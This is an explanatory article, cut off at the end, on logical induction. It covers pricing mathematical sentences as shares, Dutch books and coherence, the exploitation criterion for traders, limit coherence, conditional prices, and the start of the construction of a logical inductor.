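# Logical induction and the convergence of prices on related propositions

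## Shares in propositions and the logical induction criterion

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time can assign probabilities to mathematical statements and revise them as proofs arrive. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and presented it in *Logical Induction* (2016). The theory treats probabilities as prices. Every sentence of a formal language has a share, worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner who gives the sentence a probability of 50% will buy or sell that share for 50 cents. The only requirement on the prices, called the logical induction criterion, is roughly that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited money from them at limited risk. This criterion has many consequences, including that each sentence's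 price converges to a limit and that the prices of logically related sentences become consistent with one another.

### Doubt about an unproved theorem

Probability theory deals well with uncertainty about facts in the outside world. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer with an input wire and an output wire, running a program that the observer knows. She may be unsure of the output because a coin toss she did not see determined the input. Thinking will not help her then, so she has to look at the coin and use Bayes' theorem to revise her probabilities. She may also be unsure because she has not worked out what the program does. For example, it might compute whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even. In that case she has all the information she needs and only has to calculate the answer.

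The laws of probability do not allow this second kind of doubt. One of them requires that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it is a theorem of arithmetic, so it follows from any premise, including "1+1=2". A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be at least as sure of φ as she is that 1+1=2. If φ is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, and φ gets a probability of zero. Either way, she must already assign the probability she would assign after calculating the digit. Philosophers call such a reasoner logically omniscient, and no person or computer meets that standard.

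I. J. Good saw the difficulty in 1950. Ian Hacking (1967) and others later proposed suspending the law until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this leaves open what probability φ should have in the meantime, when a reasoner may suspect that two sentences are connected but has not proved it.

### Sure losses and coherence

The best-known argument against dropping the law altogether is about betting. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, a supplement to its entry on Bayesian epistemology, someone believes a sentence S to degree 0.51 and not-S to degree 0.51. She will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if S is true, and 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if S is false. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays $1.02 and gets back exactly $1 whether or not S is true.

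A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to one side. The encyclopedia's full-length entry, also called *Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out the general theorem that whenever someone's betting odds break the axioms of probability, there is a Dutch book at those odds. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved a converse in 1955. Roughly, odds that obey the axioms allow no Dutch book, if one restricts the kind and number of bets and states the axioms carefully.

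Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti reached the idea independently and at almost the same time, according to the chapter *The subjective theory*. Ramsey mentioned it in passing in his essay "Truth and Probability", published posthumously in 1931. De Finetti, by his own account, had a full exposition of the subjective theory of probability ready by April 1928. In *La prévision*, de Finetti (1937) called degrees of belief "coherent" when they admit no Dutch book. Ramsey treated the loss of money as secondary. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, reads Ramsey's cunning bettor as a dramatic device and the Dutch book as a symptom of a deeper problem: a person with incoherent beliefs values the same option differently depending on how it is described.

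A bet on φ and a bet on "1+1=2" are the same option if φ is a theorem, but a reasoner who has not found the proof cannot know that. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same theory, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) credit Ellery Eells with the monetary version of this point, that a bookmaker can run a Dutch book in de Finetti's sense by knowing just one logical fact that the other party does not. The encyclopedia's full-length entry adds that the beliefs that avoid the loss may be less reasonable than those that don't. Someone with no idea whether a complicated sentence is a logical truth has better grounds for a confidence of one half than for certainty, even if only certainty would avoid the loss.

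Hacking and Eells both wanted a weaker test that a limited reasoner could pass. Logical induction provides one by limiting the bookmaker. It also applies the test over time, so a reasoner can make a single bad bet and still pass, as long as it doesn't keep losing forever.

Coherence remains as the standard that prices should approach. For sentences of formal logic the relevant notion goes back to Gaifman (1964), in *Concerning measures in first order calculi*. Fix a theory, meaning a set of axioms such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Prices are coherent with respect to that theory if they meet three conditions:

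- a sentence that the theory proves has price 1;
- a sentence that the theory refutes has price 0;
- if the theory proves that φ and ψ are not both true, the price of "φ or ψ" is the price of φ plus the price of ψ.

Prices that meet these conditions describe a single probability distribution over consistent worlds. A consistent world assigns true or false to every sentence without contradicting the theory. The price of a sentence is the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. Gaifman and Snir (1982) give much the same description, using models of the language as worlds.

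Suppose, for example, that the theory leaves φ and ψ open but proves that they cannot both be true. The consistent worlds then fall into three groups, in which only φ is true, only ψ is true, or neither is true. If these groups have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the share in φ costs 20 cents, the share in ψ 30 cents and the share in "φ or ψ" 50 cents. No probabilities for the groups yield prices of 20, 30 and 60 cents. With richer sets of sentences, some prices only partly determine the others. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), which builds on Gaifman's work, is about how to set the remaining prices.

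No computer program can produce a price list that is coherent with respect to Peano arithmetic. Such a program would price every theorem at $1 and every refutable sentence at $0, so checking whether a price exceeds 50 cents would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences. A standard result of logic shows that no program can separate them. A computable reasoner can therefore be coherent only in the limit, so any workable criterion has to apply to a whole sequence of price lists.

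### Prices, proofs and plausible worlds

In this theory, a market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. On day *n* it gives every sentence φ a price Pₙ(φ), a rational number between 0 and 1. It is like a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, which a reasoner fills in one column at a time. The prices represent beliefs the reasoner has actually written down, not what she could work out with more effort. Most people know at once that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true, but with about fifteen ones in the sentence, they have to stop and count before they believe an answer.

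The market runs alongside a deductive process, a computable list of proved sentences that grows from day to day. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest thinking of a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a public database. In their standard example, the list on day *n* contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most *n* characters. The list is finite on any given day, and every theorem eventually appears on it. A good market should give high prices to sentences that the process will prove only much later.

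A plausible world on a given day assigns true or false to every sentence, obeys propositional logic (the rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if … then"), and makes everything on that day's list true. Until the process has listed "1+1=2", or sentences from which it follows by propositional logic, "1+1=2" is false in some plausible worlds. Propositional logic also treats a quantified sentence as a single unit, so in some plausible worlds "every number has property F" is true and "7 has property F" is false, until the process lists the implication that connects them. As the list grows, it rules out more worlds, and the worlds it never rules out are the consistent worlds.

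The criterion uses this loose definition of plausibility so that a trader's gains and losses are measured against what anyone could have known on the day, rather than against a complete set of mathematical truths, which nobody has.

### Traders, and why their orders must be continuous

A trader is a rule that issues an order to buy and sell shares each day. It may sell shares it does not own, and the market always takes the other side at the listed price. An order to buy three shares of φ at 40 cents and sell two shares of ψ at 30 cents costs 60 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues write this order, including the cash, as −0.6 + 3φ − 2ψ. Every such order is worth zero at that day's prices, so a trader gains only if the shares turn out to be worth more than it paid.

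The order on day *n* may depend on all prices up to and including those of day *n*, but the dependence must be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the prices changes the order only slightly. Without this restriction the project would fail, as a sentence about the market's own prices shows. A theory such as Peano arithmetic can describe computer programs, including the market, so it can express such sentences. Let χ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents.

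Suppose a trader uses a sharp cutoff, buying one share of χ if the price is below 50 cents and selling one otherwise. If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true and the share pays a dollar, so the trader gains more than 50 cents. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false and the share it sold is worth nothing, so the trader gains at least 50 cents. A trader that repeated this with a new sentence of the same kind each time the last bet had paid out would earn unlimited money from any market, so no market could satisfy the criterion.

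A trader could instead buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and move smoothly from buying to selling in between, placing no order at exactly 50 cents. Any continuous rule that buys at one price and sells at another must place no order at some price between them. At 50 cents the share in χ is badly overpriced, since χ is then false. But a continuous trader that sold heavily at 50 cents would also have to sell heavily at 49.99 cents, where χ is true and each sale loses about 50 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity restriction as finite precision, meaning that a trader can see prices only to within some small error.

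In practice, "Logical Induction" lets traders build their orders from past and present prices and rational numbers, using addition, multiplication, maximum and division by numbers no smaller than 1. These operations can express a large variety of strategies. In one example, a trader compares the price of φ with the price of its double negation, "not not-φ". If φ is cheaper by some amount δ, the trader buys δ shares of φ and sells δ shares of the double negation. At prices of 40 and 50 cents, it buys a tenth of a share for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share for 5. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps a cent. The order shrinks smoothly to nothing when the two prices approach each other, as continuity requires.

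Traders must also be efficiently computable, which means that a program can write out the trader's strategy for day *n* in a time that grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*. The market only has to be computable, so it may take far longer to set its prices than any trader takes to choose its orders. Garrabrant and colleagues do not insist that the limit on traders be polynomial, and a stricter limit would give a cruder reasoner that runs faster.

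### Exploitation and the criterion

Suppose a market always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process lists the sentence on day 10. The trader's net worth on any day is the value of its shares minus the cash it has paid. Until day 10, the shares' value depends on which plausible world one uses to assess it.

| End of day | Cash paid | Lowest plausible net worth | Highest plausible net worth |
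|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | +$4.50 |
| 10 | $5.00 | +$5.00 | +$5.00 |
| 100 | $50.00 | +$50.00 | +$50.00 |

The largest loss anyone could reasonably have feared was $4.50. From day 10 on, the trader gains 50 cents a day without risk for as long as the market keeps the price where it is. If the proof came on day 1,000 instead, the largest feared loss would rise to $499.50, which is still finite, while the gain would be unlimited.

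Exploitation generalises the example. A trader's net worth has a value for each day and each world plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if the set of all these values is bounded below and unbounded above.

Under this definition, a trader can exploit the market with shares that never pay out. Garrabrant and colleagues give the case of two sentences φ and ψ, where Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but neither sentence alone. (It cannot refute either one, since refuting one would prove the other.) A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader is ahead by at least $5 even though neither φ nor ψ will ever be proved. If the market keeps offering these prices, the trader exploits it.

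The gain may even be confined to some of the plausible worlds. For example, if the price of a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes starts at 50 cents and halves every day, a trader who buys one share daily spends less than a dollar in total. In the plausible worlds where the sentence is true, the value of the trader's holdings grows without limit, and these worlds always remain plausible because the sentence is never proved or refuted. The trader therefore exploits the market, although no bookmaker would ever pay it anything. A trader who buys a share every day at a steady 50 cents does not exploit the market, because its losses grow without limit in the plausible worlds where the sentence is false.

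A market meets the logical induction criterion, relative to a given deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A market that meets the criterion is called a logical inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues' main theorem is that for any deductive process, some computable market meets the criterion, even though the market must withstand every efficient strategy at once, including strategies designed against it. It follows that every theory whose axioms a program can list has a logical inductor. The proof constructs one by pooling the traders into a single large trader and finding prices at which that trader has next to nothing to gain. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the result as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", mainly because the algorithm is wasteful and has poor bounds on how fast its prices improve.

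The 2016 paper lists 17 properties that other writers had wanted from a reasoner about logic. Its inductor is designed to satisfy only two of them directly, computability and resistance to exploitation, and ten more follow. The algorithm is impractical, but interest in the idea has continued. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as an answer to a problem about programs that can read one another's source code. Such a program may need a degree of confidence about what another will do before it finds a proof.

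### Four questions about convergence

What we can expect of a sentence's price depends on whether the sentence is decidable, meaning that the theory proves or refutes it, and on which proofs have been found so far. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a program, prg, that takes longer and longer to run as its input grows. It always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. A claim about a single input, such as "prg(50) is 0, 1 or 2", is decidable because running the program proves it. But if the run is long, many days may pass before the deductive process finds the proof, and until then the claim is true in some plausible worlds and false in others. It is settled on the first day that it has the same truth value in all plausible worlds. The general claim that prg outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input is independent, because the theory does not prove it and, as long as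 the theory proves only truths, does not refute it. The general claim is therefore never settled.

A sentence can be settled without appearing on the list if it follows by propositional logic from sentences that do. Every decidable sentence is eventually settled. But no program can determine for every unsettled sentence whether it is decidable or independent, so a market has to price both kinds without always being able to tell them apart.

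Prices can converge in several senses, and a market can satisfy one without satisfying another. In the simplest sense, the price of a single sentence approaches a fixed value, called the limit price. This is a weak requirement, since a market that keeps "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever meets it.

The price of a decidable sentence should approach 1 if the theory proves it and 0 if the theory refutes it. The theory does not determine what price an independent sentence should approach, but one might want it to be 1 when the sentence is true of the ordinary whole numbers, as the general claim about prg is. Gaifman proposed a condition of this sort in 1964, that a reasoner's confidence in a universal claim should approach certainty as she sees more and more confirmed instances. Logical inductors do not meet this condition. Garrabrant and colleagues state in their 2017 account that the limit price of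 an independent sentence always lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the price of the general claim about prg does not approach 1, however many inputs the deductive process checks. No computable method can both be coherent in the limit and satisfy Gaifman's condition.

Prices on different sentences are coherent if a single probability distribution could produce them all. Coherence matters most for independent sentences, because no proof or disproof can move their prices to $1 or $0. If the prices of an independent φ and of not-φ both stay at 60 cents, neither price is wrong on its own, but no probability distribution could produce both.

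Finally, two reasoners may each have a market over the same theory but start with different prices. If both markets converge to the truth on decidable sentences, their prices for those sentences agree in the limit. Coherence does not require them to agree on independent sentences. One reasoner may price such a sentence φ at 20 cents and not-φ at 80, while the other prices them at 70 and 30, and each pair of prices fits a probability distribution over consistent worlds.

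Each of these questions can also be asked about timing. A result about limits doesn't establish when prices become accurate, and convergence alone is easy to achieve. A reasoner could price every sentence at zero and raise a price to one dollar only when a proof of that sentence appears. All its prices would converge, and those of decidable sentences would end up correct, but they would add no information to the list of proofs. (It would also price an independent sentence and its negation at zero forever, and a trader could exploit it by buying both.) Garrabrant and colleagues therefore look at sequences of sentences, such as the claims about prg(1), prg(2), prg(3) and so on. Prices on a sequence are right in a timely manner if the price of the *n*th sentence is close to its proper value by day *n*, with an error that tends to zero as *n* grows, even when the proof takes far longer than *n*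 days to appear.

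## Checking that prices on related propositions fit together

The prices of two sentences must approach the same limit when the theory proves them equivalent, meaning that it proves each implies the other. A theory that proves two sentences also proves that each implies the other, so any two theorems are equivalent, even if they have little in common. The same is true of any two sentences that the theory refutes. For example, Peano arithmetic proves both "There are infinitely many primes" and "91 is not a prime", so both prices approach 1.

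Similar wording does not guarantee that two propositions' prices approach the same value. The claims that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 and that the 87,654th digit is a 7 are worded almost identically, but if the first is true and the second false, their prices approach 1 and 0 respectively. Prices can also approach different values when both propositions are true of the ordinary whole numbers. For example, "1+1=2" and the general claim that prg always outputs 0, 1 or 2 are both true, but the price of "1+1=2" approaches 1, while the price of the general claim approaches something lower because the claim is independent.

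Correlated propositions can also have prices that converge to different values. Garrabrant and colleagues mention a case in which prg is more likely to output 2 on an input when another program, helper, outputs 17 on it. Learning that helper(50) is 17 is then a reason to raise the price of "prg(50) = 2". But if prg(50) turns out to be 0, the price of "prg(50) = 2" still goes to 0, while the price of "helper(50) = 17" goes to 1.

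Two logically independent sentences can stay correlated forever while their prices remain different. Suppose that in the limit, the probability is 0.38 that φ and ψ are both true, 0.42 that only φ is true, 0.02 that only ψ is true, and 0.18 that neither is true. Then φ costs 80 cents and ψ costs 40 cents. The two are correlated because φ has a probability of 95% given ψ, compared with 80% overall.

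If the theory proves that A implies B but does not prove the converse, the limit price of B is higher than that of A. The difference is exactly the limit price of "B and not A". The theory does not refute that sentence, and any sentence it does not refute has a limit price above zero.

### From a logical relation to a trade

A routine method checks whether prices respect a logical relation and finds the trade that profits if they don't. In any one world, a true sentence counts as 1 and a false sentence as 0. Many logical relations then become linear inequalities, which Garrabrant and colleagues call constraints. For example, "A implies B" fails only when A is 1 and B is 0, so it becomes B − A ≥ 0.

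Next, we replace the truth values with prices. If A costs 70 cents and B costs 60, B − A is −10 cents, which violates the constraint. The left side of the inequality also gives the portfolio to hold: one share of B bought and one share of A sold. The trader takes in 70 cents and spends 60, so it starts with 10 cents. If A and B are both true, the dollar it collects on B covers the dollar it owes on A. If both are false, it collects and owes nothing. If only B is true, it collects a dollar and owes nothing, so its gain ranges from 10 cents in the worst case to $1.10 in the best.

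The same steps work for other relations. In the table, a negative cost is money the trader receives, and a negative payoff is money the trader owes.

| What the theory proves | Constraint | Prices | Portfolio | Cost | Lowest payoff | Sure gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ are equivalent | φ − ψ = 0 | φ 40¢, ψ 50¢ | buy φ, sell ψ | −$0.10 | $0 | $0.10 |
| A implies B | B − A ≥ 0 | A 70¢, B 60¢ | buy B, sell A | −$0.10 | $0 | $0.10 |
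| φ and ψ are not both true | 1 − φ − ψ ≥ 0 | φ 60¢, ψ 55¢ | sell φ, sell ψ | −$1.15 | −$1.00 | $0.15 |
| At least one of φ and ψ is true | φ + ψ − 1 ≥ 0 | φ 20¢, ψ 30¢ | buy φ, buy ψ | $0.50 | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| φ and ψ are not both true (with a price for "φ or ψ") | "φ or ψ" − φ − ψ = 0 | φ 20¢, ψ 30¢, "φ or ψ" 60¢ | buy φ, buy ψ, sell "φ or ψ" | −$0.10 | $0 | $0.10 |

In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader pays $5 for ten shares of φ at 20 cents each and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents each, where neither sentence can be proved. Once the process has proved "φ or ψ", the shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world, and $20 in any where both sentences are true. Because both may be true, a trader can't guarantee a profit by selling both when their prices add up to more than a dollar. A proof that at least one of two sentences is true therefore only requires their prices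 to add up to at least a dollar, and a proof that they are not both true only requires the sum to be at most a dollar. A proof that exactly one is true requires the prices to add up to a dollar.

Checking sentences two at a time can miss a sure gain. Suppose the theory proves that no two of three sentences are true together, and each costs 40 cents. The prices of any two add up to 80 cents, which is below the one-dollar ceiling. But a trader who sells all three receives $1.20 and will never owe more than a dollar.

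A complete check starts from the patterns of truth and falsehood that the theory allows. This example has four, since either none of the sentences is true or exactly one is. The prices fit together if they are a weighted average of these patterns, with weights that add up to 1. Prices of 30 cents fit together, with a weight of 0.3 on each pattern that has one true sentence and 0.1 on the pattern that has none. Prices of 40 cents don't, because the weights would have to add up to at least 1.2. If the prices of a finite set of sentences are not such an average, a standard result about convex sets guarantees that some portfolio's lowest payoff is greater than its cost.

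The definition of exploitation counts losses in every plausible world, so the trader has to wait until the relation is settled. Before the deductive process has settled "A implies B", there is a plausible world where A is true and B is false. There, the trader who sold A and bought B owes a dollar and has only 10 cents to set against it. (Over a long sequence of sentences related in the same way, a logical inductor's prices come to respect the relation before it is settled.)

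The trader must also be able to repeat the trade. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it is a logical inductor. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, including the prices of theorems, and the market would still meet the criterion. But if A stays at 70 cents and B at 60 after the implication is settled, the trader earns at least $100 in a thousand days, and its profit keeps growing without limit. The criterion rules out unlimited profit of this kind.

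### Why the limit prices are coherent

These trades are enough to prove that a logical inductor's limit prices are coherent, a result Garrabrant and colleagues call limit coherence. The proof relies on another of their theorems, that every price in a logical inductor has a limit, and establishes Gaifman's three conditions for coherence one at a time.

Suppose the limit prices break one of these conditions by more than some positive amount ε. The daily prices approach their limits, so from some day on they break the condition by more than ε as well. The process also settles the relevant theorem on some day. Let *s* be the later of the two days. A trader does nothing up to day *s* and then places the same order every day, which depends on how the condition fails:

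- If the theory proves φ but φ costs less than 1 − ε, the trader buys a share of φ. The share is worth a dollar in every plausible world.
- If the theory refutes φ but φ costs more than ε, the trader sells a share of φ and will never owe anything on it.
- If φ and ψ exclude each other and "φ or ψ" is too cheap, the trader buys a share of "φ or ψ" and sells one share each of φ and ψ. These holdings cancel in every plausible world, which leaves the difference in price.
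- If "φ or ψ" is too expensive, the trader does the opposite.

Each order gains more than ε in every plausible world, so by day *n* the trader has made at least ε × (*n* − *s*). With an ε of 2 cents and an *s* of 1,000, that is $100 by day 6,000. Because the trader's net worth is never negative and grows without limit, the trader exploits the market. A logical inductor therefore cannot break any of the conditions.

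The orders do not depend on the prices, so they satisfy the continuity requirement. The trader does not need to work out when the prices have settled down, because its program contains the number *s*. Nobody has to know the right value of *s*, because the criterion applies to every efficiently computable trader, and for each violation one of these traders has the right value. For the same reason, the proof does not show on what day a given set of prices will start to fit together.

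The equivalence and implication rules follow from Gaifman's conditions. A sentence and its negation exclude each other, and "φ or not-φ" is a theorem, so their limit prices add up to 1. If the theory proves that A implies B, then A and not-B exclude each other, so their limit prices add up to the price of "A or not-B", which is at most 1. The price of not-B is 1 minus the price of B, so the price of A is at most the price of B. If the theory also proves that B implies A, the two prices are equal.

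Garrabrant and colleagues prove more generally that the limit price of any fixed portfolio lies between the portfolio's lowest and highest values across all consistent worlds. For example, if the theory proves that exactly three of seven sentences are true, a portfolio with one share of each is worth $3 in every consistent world. The seven limit prices therefore add up to $3, even if no one can tell which three sentences are true.

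### A probability distribution over completions

Garrabrant and colleagues (2017) state limit coherence in terms of completions. A completion of a theory is a consistent set of sentences that contains the theory and, for every sentence of the language, either that sentence or its negation. It amounts to the same thing as a consistent world. Limit coherence means that the limit prices define a probability distribution over completions, where the limit price of φ is the probability that a randomly drawn completion contains φ.

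Peano arithmetic has too many completions to list with a probability next to each, but one can picture them as paths through a branching tree. Each fork in the tree corresponds to a sentence of the language, with the sentences taken in some fixed order. At the first fork, a path goes one way if the first sentence is true and the other way if it is false. The next fork does the same for the second sentence, and so on. A completion is an endless path that never contradicts the theory.

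The probability of reaching a given fork is the limit price of the conjunction of the answers so far. For example, φ might have a limit price of 70 cents, "φ and ψ" 30 cents and "φ and not-ψ" 40 cents. Then 0.7 of the probability goes down the branch where φ is true, and at the next fork it divides into 0.3 and 0.4. Gaifman's conditions ensure that the tree starts with a total probability of 1, that the amounts leaving each fork add up to the amount that reached it, and that nothing goes down a branch that the theory refutes. These amounts determine the whole distribution, which assigns probabilities to sets of completions, such as all those that contain φ. A single completion may have probability zero.

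This picture also explains how the price of prg's general claim can stay below 1 when the theory proves every instance of it. Every completion contains the claims about prg(1), prg(2), prg(3) and so on. But the theory does not prove the general claim, so some completions contain its negation, which says that prg outputs something other than 0, 1 or 2 on some input. These completions are consistent because they don't identify that input as any particular whole number. They describe structures in which the axioms hold but that also contain "nonstandard" numbers beyond 1, 2, 3 and so on. The distribution gives these completions some probability, and coherence alone does not forbid this.

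Logical induction is a computable method with coherent limits, but Garrabrant and colleagues note that Demski published an earlier one in 2012. In their view, the main appeal of logical inductors is that their prices become reasonable in a timely manner.

### How quickly the gap between equivalent sentences closes

Limit coherence implies that the prices of φ and its double negation, "not not-φ", approach the same value, but it does not rule out a gap that closes extremely slowly. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate how to write a trading order with a strategy that trades the two sentences against each other. A short calculation that goes beyond their example shows what this strategy implies about the gap.

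Let gₙ be the price of "not not-φ" on day *n* minus the price of φ. The trader exchanges gₙ shares at a profit of gₙ each, so it makes gₙ² in cash.

The shares themselves cancel from the first day, so the trader's net worth on day *n* is the same in every plausible world:

g₁² + g₂² + … + gₙ²

This sum is never negative, so the trader would exploit the market if the sum grew without limit. The trader is efficiently computable because its order for each day is a short formula, and no efficiently computable trader can exploit a logical inductor. The squared gaps must therefore have a finite sum.

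If the squared gaps sum to $2, for example, the gap can be 10 cents or more on at most 200 days. The gap must tend to zero, since otherwise the trader would collect some fixed amount infinitely often, and it must shrink fast enough that the sum of its squares stays finite. Suppose the gap on day *n* is one dollar divided by the square root of *n*. It falls to about 3 cents by day 1,000 and to a tenth of a cent by day 1,000,000. Its square is 1/*n*, and the sum of these squares passes $7 by day 1,000 and $14 by day 1,000,000. The sum has no upper limit, so this gap shrinks too slowly for a logical inductor.

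If the gap is 1/*n* dollars, the squares never add up to more than $1.65, so this trader does not exploit the market. But the trade cannot lose money in any plausible world, so another trader can multiply every order by *n*. Its daily gain is then *n* × 1/*n*², or 1/*n*, which again adds up to an unlimited amount. A trader could even multiply its orders by 2ⁿ and still be efficiently computable, because 2ⁿ takes only about *n* binary digits to write down. The sum of 2ⁿ × gₙ² must therefore be finite too, so from some day on the gap must be below 2^(−n/2) dollars, a limit that halves every two days.

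We can't tell from this when that day comes. A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on finitely many days, so we could set the prices of φ and its double negation a dollar apart for the first million days. The sum of the squared gaps would then be at least a million, but still finite.

The argument extends to any two sentences that the theory proves equivalent. Until the equivalence is settled, some plausible worlds make one sentence true and the other false, so the trader can fall into debt in those worlds. But the trader never trades more than one share of each sentence a day, so if the equivalence is settled on day 1,000, the debt never reaches $1,000. From that day on, all the shares it has ever traded cancel out, and its net worth is again the sum of the squared gaps. The version with 2ⁿ also works, with a much larger but still finite debt before the equivalence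 is settled.

If A implies B, the trader acts only when A costs more than B, and the number of shares it trades equals the price difference in dollars. If A costs 70 cents and B costs 60, it sells a tenth of a share of A, buys a tenth of a share of B and gains at least one cent. The sum of the squares of these differences must also be finite. B can cost more than A forever, because a trader cannot make a sure gain from that.

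### Prices conditional on another sentence

In probability theory, the probability of φ given ψ is the probability that both are true divided by the probability of ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues define conditional prices in the same way. If "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents and ψ costs 50, the price of φ given ψ is 60 cents.

A trader can bet on φ at this price by combining two ordinary trades. It buys one share of "φ and ψ" for 30 cents and sells 0.6 shares of ψ for the same amount, so the combination costs nothing.

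| World | Share of "φ and ψ" | 0.6 shares of ψ sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ and ψ both true | +$1.00 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 |
| ψ true, φ false | $0 | −$0.60 | −$0.60 |
| ψ false | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The result is the same as buying a share of φ for 60 cents with a full refund if ψ is false.

On an early day, dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ can give an impossible conditional probability. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market whose prices for these two sentences still don't fit the meaning of "and" on day 17. The price of "φ and ψ" might be 0.12 and the price of ψ 0.01, although the conjunction cannot be true unless ψ is. The division then gives a conditional probability of 1,200%. To prevent this, the researchers set the conditional price to 1 whenever the price of the conjunction is at least the price of ψ, including when both are zero.

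A price of 12 cents for the conjunction and 1 cent for ψ also violates the implication from the conjunction to ψ. A trader can sell the conjunction, buy ψ and gain at least 11 cents. The trader need not wait for a proof, since the implication holds by propositional logic in every plausible world. Such errors must therefore disappear over time in a logical inductor, and in the limit the conjunction never costs more than ψ. If the theory does not refute ψ, the price of ψ stays above zero in the limit, and the conditional price converges to the ordinary conditional probability. This probability is computed by keeping only the completions of the theory that contain ψ and scaling up their probabilities to a total of 1.

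Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result, called closure under conditioning. Replacing each day's prices in a logical inductor with the prices conditional on ψ produces a logical inductor for the theory with ψ added as an axiom. All the results about logical inductors, including those about timing, then apply to the conditional prices. The theorem also covers an infinite list of new axioms if a program can generate them efficiently, with the prices on day *n* conditional on the first *n* axioms. Conditioning can therefore turn a logical inductor for a theory with no axioms into one for Peano arithmetic.

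The proof converts a trader that exploits the conditional market into one that exploits the original. Whenever the trader in the conditional market buys φ, its counterpart in the original market buys the refundable bet from the table. In worlds where ψ is true, the two have the same gains and losses. In worlds where ψ is false, the counterpart neither gains nor loses. So if a trader could exploit the conditional market, its counterpart could exploit the original, which is impossible because the original market is a logical inductor.

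When the conjunction costs more than ψ, the refundable bet would amount to paying more than a dollar for φ, while the trader in the conditional market pays exactly a dollar because of the cap. The counterpart stops buying on these days. It misses no profit, because a share bought for a dollar can never make one. Continuity requires it to reduce its purchases gradually, which can cost it up to 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day *n*. Over all days, this adds up to at most one dollar, too little to affect whether it exploits the market.

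The other difficulty is division by a price close to zero. With a single ψ that the theory does not refute, the limit price is positive, so the problem can arise on only finitely many days. An infinite list of axioms is harder. Garrabrant and colleagues use the example of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for sets. If a market treated these axioms as independent coin tosses, it would give the first ten together a probability of about one in a thousand, and the whole infinite list a probability of zero. They prove that in a logical inductor, for any list of sentences that a program can generate and that is consistent with the theory, the limit price of the first *n* sentences taken together never falls below some fixed positive number, however large *n* becomes.

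Not every well-known way of assigning probabilities has this property. The universal semimeasure is an idealised method of predicting sequences of bits that goes back to Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. It could in principle be applied to logic by numbering all sentences and treating their truth values as the sequence. But the probability it gives to the first *n* axioms of Peano arithmetic together tends to zero as *n* grows. Garrabrant and colleagues warn that probabilities conditional on those axioms may therefore misbehave.

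Closure under conditioning holds trivially when the theory refutes ψ. Adding ψ as an axiom then makes the theory inconsistent, so after some day no plausible worlds remain. From then on, a trader's net worth takes no new values, so no trader can exploit any market, and the conditional prices meet the criterion whatever they are.

The theorem also does not mean that a logical inductor revises its prices by conditioning. Suppose the price of φ given ψ is 60 cents today, and the process proves ψ tomorrow. A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule and learns nothing else would then price φ at 60 cents, but a logical inductor may set another price. If ψ is a theorem, the price of φ and its price given ψ have the same limit, but the criterion does not fix either price on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge in their 2017 account that the way their algorithm revises its prices is not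 very transparent, and they leave open whether a more principled description exists of how a single new proof should change prices.

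## Building a market that meets the criterion, and how slowly it converges

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing a program that sets prices without checking which sentences are true. Each day the program lists the traders, caps each one's losses, adds up their orders and searches for prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

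### Listing the traders

The market must withstand every efficiently computable trader, so its algorithm needs a list that includes them all. No general method can tell which programs run in polynomial time, so Garrabrant and colleagues use a standard trick and pair every program with every polynomial. On day *n*, the program in each pair runs for at most the number of steps that its polynomial allows. If it doesn't produce a valid order in that time, it orders nothing that day. The time limit makes every pair an efficient trader, and every efficient trader appears at least once, paired with a polynomial that gives it enough time.

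Trader number *k* joins the pool on day *k*, so there are only *n* traders to simulate on day *n*. A trader that starts late misses its gains on only finitely many days, so if it could have exploited the market from day 1, it can still do so from day *k*.

### Capping losses in every plausible world

If the program added up all the orders, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. It therefore makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and cuts back each copy's orders so that the copy never loses more than its budget in any plausible world.

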